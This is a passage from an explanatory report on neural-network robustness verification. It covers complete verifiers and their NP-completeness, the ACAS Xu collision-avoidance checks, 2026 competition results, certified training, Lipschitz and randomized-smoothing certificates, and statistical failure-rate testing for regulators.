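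In practice, the verifier begins with an attack, since a single counterexample proves that the network is not robust. If the attack fails, the verifier tries bound propagation without any splits. It starts branch and bound only if the bounds are inconclusive, and it keeps attacking the subproblems as it splits, because counterexamples are often easier to find in a smaller region.

Current tools combine the three families. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with limits computed by bound propagation. NeuralSAT, which came second that year, combines bounds with a method from logic solvers that learns from each contradiction, a more developed form of what Reluplex did. The paper also describes a new step in α,β-CROWN that removes parts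 of a subproblem already known to be safe. On one set of control problems, this step cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

None of these methods is fast on every network, and probably no method can be. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input within stated limits whose output is also within stated limits. A search for a counterexample is a problem of this form.

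The easy step is that anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the network on it. The harder step is to show that a network can represent any 3-SAT problem, a logic puzzle for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write "not C" as 1 − C. If q1, q2 and q3 are the three parts of a clause, one ReLU can evaluate it:

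y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

The result for each clause is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. These results sum to the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds, so finding an input with that output solves the puzzle.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof must exclude those values. We can do this by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for every input x, since for x from 0 to 1 the expression is zero only at the two ends. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this step does not work, because it allows x = 0.5, but using the one above instead fixes the proof, and the theorem is still true.

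A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 such problems, half of them solvable, written in this way as networks with up to 100 inputs. The benchmark is meant to catch faulty verifiers, which is possible because the right answers are known in advance.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks of a given size and implies very little about a particular one, since networks trained to recognise digits do not normally encode logic puzzles. The number of ReLUs that remain undecided over the perturbation set predicts difficulty much better than the total number. If none are undecided, a single linear program is enough, however large the network is. Most of the digit images that Tjeng and colleagues verified needed no search, while the search trees that Ren and colleagues recorded ranged from 163 subproblems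 for one network to 2,535 for another. NP-completeness would therefore not excuse a manufacturer from trying to verify a network, although an authority could not assume that the attempt will finish.

A counterexample is a single input, but no known method keeps every proof of robustness short. A branch-and-bound proof consists of all the cases the verifier eliminated, and the number of cases can double with each additional undecided ReLU.

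### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The first serious test of complete verification on a system meant for a regulated field was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had worked with a table that gave the right advice for each situation, but it took up more than 2 gigabytes, and there was concern about fitting it into avionics hardware that needs official approval. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

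Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values).

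Earlier safety work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that simulation could not rule out faults between the simulated points, and used Reluplex to check ten properties on an early prototype of the networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
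| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
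| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

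The times add up to a little over ten days, not counting the five timeouts. For the 41 proofs of property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits, or some 37,000 per network, which is a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations.

Property 3 applies to every distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and both aircraft flying at high speed. Larger regions are usually harder to verify because more ReLUs can change state within them. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs to one of the networks. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes up to a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for changes up to 0.1. For another, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the maximal safe radius is between the two.

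Current tools need less than two minutes per question. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties and checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, answered all of them within the 116-second limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. They answered every question on which Reluplex had timed out. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, is now at least 1,500 times faster to prove, although some of the gain comes from running on GPUs.

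SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the same competition, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack and then bound propagation, without splitting. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs, so this incomplete method left most of the true properties of these networks unproved.

A definite answer still needs interpretation. When 35 networks violated property 2, the specification was at fault, and a review concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a real disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Even the successful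 proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that an aircraft following this advice would avoid a collision.

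## How large and how accurate are the networks that can be verified today?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters (the weights and constants set in training), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The verifier α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. On two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the same tool left 77 of 200 questions undecided. Whether a verifier can handle a network therefore depends less on the network's size than on how many inputs may change and by how much, which operations the network uses, and how its developers trained it.

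### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track, up from 7 tools and 16 benchmarks in the 2025 edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. A benchmark is a set of related questions, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The teams chose the main-track benchmarks by vote, and these contained 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Another six benchmarks were in a second track. Every team used a rented machine of equal cost, and ten chose one with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. All but two benchmarks had a total time limit of at most six hours, so most questions had limits between 20 seconds and ten minutes.

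On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so the maximum score in the main track is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
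| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding tool, came second in its first year of competing. SuperSimple, the basic entry that never splits a problem into smaller ones, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

The scores rank the tools against each other and don't measure the share of questions each one answered. For example, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a set of road-sign networks although it left a fifth of the questions undecided. It answered 93.8% of the questions overall, including every question about tiny sentence classifiers, which made up nearly a third of the total. Without those, its rate falls to 90.9%.

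Developers also tune their tools to the competition's benchmarks. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers as an ordinary user would, on 79 image networks. They found that no tool was best on every question, and that the leading tools often solved different ones. A manufacturer that runs one verifier with its default settings will probably see a lower success rate than in the competition, and may benefit from running several.

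### What was allowed to change

α,β-CROWN answered every question on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and a set of aircraft-maintenance networks from Collins Aerospace. On five others it answered more than 91%. The remaining six, where it answered less than 90%, all consist of image classifiers. The table covers five of these six, along with four benchmarks that have large networks but higher success rates.

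| Networks | Parameters | What may change | Proved / violated / undecided | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 colour values | 18 / 0 / 0 | 100% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 inputs | 8 / 12 / 1 | 95.2% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 inputs | 20 / 12 / 0 | 100% |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera position or angle | 93 / 6 / 1 | 99.0% |
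| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | All 3,072 colour values | 127 / 33 / 40 | 80.0% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | All 9,408 colour values | 139 / 38 / 23 | 88.5% |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | All colour values, by up to 1–15 steps | 0 / 36 / 9 | 80.0% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | All 784 or 3,072 values | 25 / 127 / 28 | 84.4% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | All 3,072 colour values, by up to 1 step | 123 / 0 / 77 | 61.5% |

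The image generators and lattice networks are large but have very few inputs, so a verifier can split the input range directly, as it does for ACAS Xu. Each generator takes a distance and four random numbers and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network, joined to the generator, estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance the generator was given.

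The VGG16 result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not that VGG16 is robust at a limit like 8/255. The benchmark's description doesn't specify how many of the 18 questions involve only a few pixels, or how far each value may move. A question in which only one pixel changes is easier to verify, because the verifier can tell from the start whether most of the network's ReLUs are active or inactive.

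The indoor object-recognition networks have a more realistic specification, in which the camera moves or turns slightly. But the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration on most robots.

ResNets are deep image networks with connections that skip some layers. The two CIFAR-100 ResNets have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the image. The benchmark's designers left out every image that basic bound propagation could verify and kept some with known counterexamples. So the 80% is the share of hard questions that α,β-CROWN answered, not the networks' certified accuracy. The same applies to TinyImageNet.

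The road-sign networks use only +1 or −1 as weights in their convolutional layers, which saves memory and energy in a vehicle. They recognise between 81.5% and 96.5% of German road signs, but no tool proved any robustness property for them. Most of the 45 properties were false, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Vision transformers process an image as a series of patches. A step called attention sets how much each patch influences the others, and it multiplies computed values together. Fixing the state of every ReLU therefore no longer makes the margin a weighted sum, so the argument that branch and bound must eventually finish doesn't apply. The competition's two transformers are deliberately small, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even at this size, α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of a single step for only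 123 of the 200 images.

One tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 of these images, but the 61.5% figure is safer to rely on. ACT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this one would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample.

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that the usual programs for bound propagation need a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds to fit on one GPU. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over several GPUs. This lets larger networks fit in memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases a complete verifier may have to examine.

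### Training a network to be provable

Developers can make a network much easier to verify by training it with verification in mind. Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that shrinks as the margins on the training examples grow. *Certified training* computes the loss from a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, rather than from the margin at the original input.

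The two-input network from the first section shows how much this changes. With two classes, a margin of m gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)) under cross-entropy, the usual measure. For the input (1, 0) and an ε of 0.5, the three kinds of training would see these values:

| Training | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13, at the original input | 0.000002 |
| Adversarial | 3, at the worst input an attack can find | 0.049 |
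| Certified | 0, the bound from treating each unit separately | 0.69 |

Ordinary training would barely change this network, because the loss is already close to zero. Certified training would keep changing the weights until the lower bound was well above zero, so that the quick calculation that produced the bound would also prove robustness.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds each unit separately. Its bounds are very loose, yet Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

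The price of certified training is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Intervals widen as they pass through large weights, so the network has to keep its weights under control, and that limits how closely it can fit the data. Recent methods try to reduce the cost by mixing in adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average:

loss = w · certified loss + (1 − w) · adversarial loss

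Another, SABR, applies interval bounds only to a smaller box around an adversarial example. Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the final certificate, because a verifier still checks the trained network.

The competition includes questions about six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is at least the certified accuracy, and at most the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out.

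| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
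| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues tested misclassified about 5% of unaltered images. The standard-width network trained for perturbations of up to 2/255 misclassifies about 16%, and the one trained for 8/255 about 43%. The proof for the 8/255 network covers about a third of the images, and few manufacturers would accept a 43% error rate to get it.

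At 8/255, faster verifiers would raise these networks' certified accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points, even if they turned every timeout into a proof. They would help more at 2/255, where it is still unclear whether the wide network is more robust than the narrower one.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts (about 5%) timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using roughly 35 days of computing time in total. The competition used 60 of these problems, deliberately overrepresenting hard ones, with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and Vibecheck solved 33.

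A single pair of standard and certified accuracies also doesn't fully describe a training method, because developers can trade one for the other by changing the method's settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for the best combinations of the two. They found that earlier papers had often tuned their methods poorly, and that recent advances were smaller than claimed, especially at larger values of ε. SABR generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy mattered more. A manufacturer may therefore be able to improve on both published accuracies by tuning the method better.

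### Ten networks from one recipe

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples, so runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on handwritten digits with different seeds and stopped each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They gave α,β-CROWN up to five minutes to verify each of 100 images per network.

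The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.057 percentage points. At an ε of 0.007, slightly below 2/255, their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. On a second task, recognising frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Some of the spread on the digits comes from the choice of ε. Average certified robustness dropped from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so in this range a small difference between two networks has a large effect on the result. Le and Cao also used ordinary training, so their figures don't show how much results vary under certified training. This weakens their comparison with eleven published papers, which reported gains of at most 9.85 points and gave no confidence intervals. The spread is still a good reason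 to ask for results from several seeds before accepting that one training method is better than another.

A certificate applies to one set of weights. If a manufacturer retrains a network with the same program and data, the new network can have the same accuracy but provable robustness on far fewer images. An authority could therefore approve a specific trained network based on its certificates, but it should not extend that approval to versions retrained with the same recipe, which would each need their own verification.

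A manufacturer could train ten networks and submit the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this tunes the random seed on the test data, and that a lucky network may not do as well on new images. They split their 100 images in half and compared the networks' rankings on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 for the digits, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other, but it was as low as 0.311 for the Mars photographs.

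The objection affects the use of certified accuracy to predict robustness on other images, but the proofs remain valid for the images they cover, however the manufacturer chose the network. To address it, an authority could let the manufacturer choose any network, then run the verifier on images that played no part in the choice.

### How far verification reaches into language models

The tiny sentence classifiers in the competition come from a benchmark called safeNLP. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into numbers. A small network with 128 ReLUs then sorts the sentences into two classes, for example to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks only the small network, not Sentence-BERT. For each sentence, the benchmark includes many rewordings and uses the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the resulting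 points. The verifier has to show that the network assigns the right class to every point in the box.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs say nothing about a rewording that falls outside the box. A counterexample, in turn, may be a point that no actual sentence produces.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to a complete language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The paper tests whether the model's highest-scoring next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible tokens, and tracking every score closely would take too much computation, so the method does this for only some of them. Part of its bound is an estimate from measurements, doubled for safety, so the result is not a strict proof.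 It also covers only one token, not a whole answer.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness on large networks. They compute a set that is certain to contain every possible output and check that set against the specification. The developers of NeuralSAT are working on a version of this approach for large GPT models in *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper that Ladner and colleagues cite.

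*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes formal verification as limited to small networks so far, but predicts that proving individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. It also notes that while a value of ε is enough to define the perturbation set for an image, nobody has yet found an adequate mathematical description of the changes that preserve a sentence's meaning. Without one, it is unclear what a verifier should prove for text, and faster computers will not solve that problem.

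## What other kinds of robustness certificate exist, and what does each promise?

A complete verifier needs the network's weights and may run for hours without reaching an answer. Four other kinds of certificate avoid at least one of these problems. Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates still prove something about every input in the perturbation set. Randomized smoothing and statistical certificates rely on random sampling, so they hold only at a stated confidence level.

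### Bound propagation without splitting

A verifier can stop after bound propagation, without dividing the problem into cases. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, it proves robustness as conclusively as a complete verifier would. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and more computing time will not change it.

The two-ReLU network used earlier to explain complete verification shows how soon this can happen. Its margin is 0.6 − h1 + 2·h2, which is at least 0.1 for every x, so the network is robust at every ε. Bounding each unit separately proves robustness only for ε below 0.6, and the triangle relaxation only for ε below 0.7. The ε at which a method stops finding proofs is therefore a poor guide to how robust the network is.

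Interval arithmetic and linear bounds are faster than complete methods. Li and colleagues compare running times for a network with l layers of w units each. Interval arithmetic takes time proportional to l·w², linear bounds take time proportional to l·w³, and a complete method takes time proportional to 2^(l·w) in the worst case. Doubling the width of the layers multiplies the time by four for interval arithmetic and by eight for linear bounds, but it squares the worst-case time for a complete method.

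Better bounds help, but Li and colleagues cite a theorem that limits what fast methods can prove. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast method can always prove at least some fixed fraction of the distance over which a network is robust.

In practice, it helps to try several methods. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested a digit-recognition network on which at most 48% of the images could be robust. A quick method based on linear programming proved 14% of the images robust. Semidefinite programming, which is slower and usually tighter, proved 22% in 156 minutes. Running the quick method first and the slow one only on the remaining images proved 36% in 72 minutes.

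The two percentages add up exactly, so the methods apparently certified different images, although the tighter one should have certified every image the looser one did. Maleki and Adibi attribute this to the slow solver, which often failed to converge. They also note that a network trained with one method's bounds may verify poorly with another's, but a proof from any one sound verifier is enough.

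### Lipschitz certificates

Another way to get a proof is to limit how fast the margin can change. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d never changes the margin by more than K·d. The number K is a Lipschitz constant, and the network's answer stays the same throughout a distance ε if

margin at x > K·ε

The guaranteed radius is therefore the margin divided by K. With more than two classes, the condition must hold between the correct class and each of the others.

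Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive K from the layers one at a time. For each layer, they find the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A ReLU never increases a distance, so multiplying the layers' factors together gives a valid K. For the two-input network from the first section, the factors for L2 distance are:

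- First layer: √2, or about 1.41
- Second layer: about 3.62
- Margin, which is 3·z3 + z4: √10, or about 3.16

Their product is about 16.18. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 13, so the guaranteed radius is 13 / 16.18, or about 0.80. The true radius is 1, because the nearest input where the classes tie is (0, 0).

The result is much worse for most deep networks. The direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, but the product is calculated as if they always coincided. If each of 20 layers added a factor of 1.5 to the overestimate, K would be more than 3,000 times too large and the radius too small by the same factor.

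Researchers avoid this by building networks from layers that leave distances unchanged, as a rotation does. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to 2 billion parameters and tested them on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. At an L2 distance of 36/255, their best network had a standard accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. For a distance of 1, they trained a separate network, which reached 41.0% and 22.4%.

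A distance of 36/255 is very small for such pictures. It allows one colour value to change by 36 steps, or all 150,528 values to change by less than a tenth of a step each. At this distance, the larger network improved only modestly on the 40.7% reached by an earlier network with 86 million parameters, which was trained with additional computer-generated images. The improvement was substantial at a distance of 1, where the best earlier result that Hu and colleagues list was 14.2%.

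On CIFAR-10, their network with 512 million parameters classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at 108/255. That distance allows all 3,072 colour values to change by just under 2 steps at once, so it almost includes the 2/255 setting from the previous section. The standard-width network trained for 2/255 had a higher certified accuracy at that setting, 66.04%, but classified only 83.54% of unaltered images correctly. A Lipschitz network may suit a manufacturer better if errors on ordinary inputs are the main concern, although this network needed extra generated training data.

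Once K is known, a system can check every decision it makes in service, including those on inputs that nobody has examined before, because each check takes one subtraction and one comparison per competing class. A local robustness proof from a complete verifier covers only the inputs that someone chose in advance. The system still needs a safe response for outputs that fail the check. Every certificate also depends on a correct K, and rounding errors can make the computed value too small.

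### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses a network to build a new classifier and gives a guarantee for that classifier, not for the original network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* how to do this for a network of any size or design. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common class. It draws the noise for each colour value independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ (sigma).

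Suppose that the network gives the top class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than a half. The vote then stays the same for every alteration with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ^-1(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ^-1 is its inverse. If σ is 0.5 and p is at least 0.99, Φ^-1(p) is at least 2.326, so R is about 1.16. This version of the formula needs an estimate only for the top class, because it assumes that a single other class gets all the remaining votes.

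The proof limits how many votes an attacker can take away. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the most vulnerable network has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the attacker's move. Even for that network, the top class keeps a share of Φ(Φ^-1(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 1 reduces the share from 99% to about 63%, and a move of 1.16 reduces it to 50%, at which point another class can win. The boundaries of a real network are not flat, so the top class may still win after larger moves, but nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

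No computer can run the network on all possible noisy copies, so p must be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence. If that limit is one half or less, their program abstains.

Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free flight hours, and larger radii soon require an impractical number of votes. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million, all unanimous. Higher confidence requires a much smaller sacrifice. With the same 100,000 votes, cutting the chance of a wrong certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the maximum radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

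On 500 ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results with the best σ for each distance:

| L2 distance | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 44% | 12% |

A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. At that distance, this smoothed network from 2019 has a much higher certified accuracy than the 2-billion-parameter Lipschitz network from 2026, which reaches 22.4%. However, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and certification takes a lot of computing, at 110 seconds per photograph on a graphics card of the time.

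The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so if a manufacturer installs the bare network to save time, the product has no certificate. The smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for every decision. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, a prediction using 100 copies of each photograph took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

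An attacker can exploit this by looking for an alteration that brings the vote close to a tie. The system then abstains much more often, even if the alteration is within the certified radius. Abstaining may be acceptable when a doctor can look at the scan instead, but could be dangerous in a system that has to steer.

Later research has mostly tried to reduce smoothing's drawbacks. An ordinarily trained network tends to change its answers under heavy noise, so smoothing usually needs a network trained on noisy images, which can lower its accuracy on clean ones. One solution is to remove the noise first with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This works well for small radii but can be very slow. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report that one such method took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image using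 10,000 noisy copies.

Lei and colleagues instead trained one network to handle the noise and classify the picture in a single pass. Compared with a leading diffusion method, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher on average, and it used 85 times less computation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) keeps the diffusion model but trains the classifier to tolerate the errors that model introduces. At a distance of 1.25 on handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0%.

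In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the sampling. They run the network once, approximate its response to noise with a straight-line formula, and draw random samples from a simple distribution fitted to that approximation. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this is up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but their confidence limit covers the error from sampling the approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the real network. Until someone bounds that difference, an authority has less reason to rely on these certificates than on those from ordinary smoothing.

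Smoothing also applies to data other than images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses it to detect attacks on computer networks. The share of inputs that survived a test attack was up to 30 percentage points above the certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to cautious limits on p, calculated from just 200 noisy copies per input, but part of it arises because the attack figure counts only inputs that the classifier originally got right.

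### Testing against a failure rate fixed in advance

Statistical certificates put an upper limit on how often a network fails under random disturbances when nobody is attacking it. This is a more modest aim than that of smoothing, which uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against attackers. Levy and Perl propose a procedure for regulators based on statistical certificates. An authority sets an acceptable failure rate, δ (delta), and a range of disturbances, ε. The developer then tests the system with two sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system passes if the upper limit on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

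RoMA estimates the failure rate around a single input. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the steps:

1. Create a large number of copies of an image, for example 1,000, and alter each at random by up to ε per colour value.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make them fit better, and test again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
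4. Use the curve's average and standard deviation to calculate how likely a wrong class is to exceed a chosen confidence threshold.

The method fits a normal curve to the wrong-class scores because failures may be too rare to count. If the scores are normally distributed, a moderate sample is enough to estimate how often they reach a level not seen in the sample.

In Levy and Katz's worked example, the confidence scores average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a robustness score of 95.91%. A wrong class scores higher than the correct one whenever its confidence is above 0.5, which on the fitted curve is true for almost half of the copies. The robustness score is still high because RoMA counts a mistake only if the network makes it with at least 60% confidence.

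Levy and Katz justify this by expecting a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. Without such a warning, the score would be seriously misleading. An authority would therefore have to set both the confidence threshold and the failure rate. Levy and Perl use δ for both, which could cause confusion in a legal document.

Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and about 90% in another. Passing the normality test doesn't show that the curve is accurate at the extreme scores that matter. A rate of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, but a sample of 1,000 seldom extends much beyond three, so the test has almost no data for detecting errors further out.

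gRoMA extends the estimate to a whole category of inputs by averaging RoMA's results over a set of representative images. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images for each CIFAR-10 category and obtained scores from 99.52% to 99.91% in less than 21 minutes per category. For aeroplanes, which scored highest, they used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, so the score may not apply to other types.

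They limited the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sample's average is far from the true average. Their margin was 5 percentage points, so a category with an estimated failure rate of 0.09% could really have a rate of about 5%. The inequality also requires a range that contains every possible score. With the full range from 0 to 1 and 100 images, the chance that the average is too high by more than 5 points could be as high as 61%. They reported chances below 0.16% by assuming that scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, which again relies on the assumption of normality.

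### How well does the proposal hold up?

Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) ran it in *Towards Robust LLMs* on six small artificial networks with true failure rates between about 11% and 95%, and the largest difference was one percentage point. They also tried five queries about ACAS Xu networks, but the exact method timed out after 24 hours on all of them, so RoMA's estimates could not be checked there.

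This is weak support for using RoMA in aviation. At failure rates of 11% or more, running 10,000 random inputs and counting the failures would give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate. The bell curve is meant for failures too rare to count, and the experiment included none. The same objection applies to a test with spelling mistakes, in which the scores failed the normality test but the estimate, 94.44%, was close to the exact value of 94.61%.

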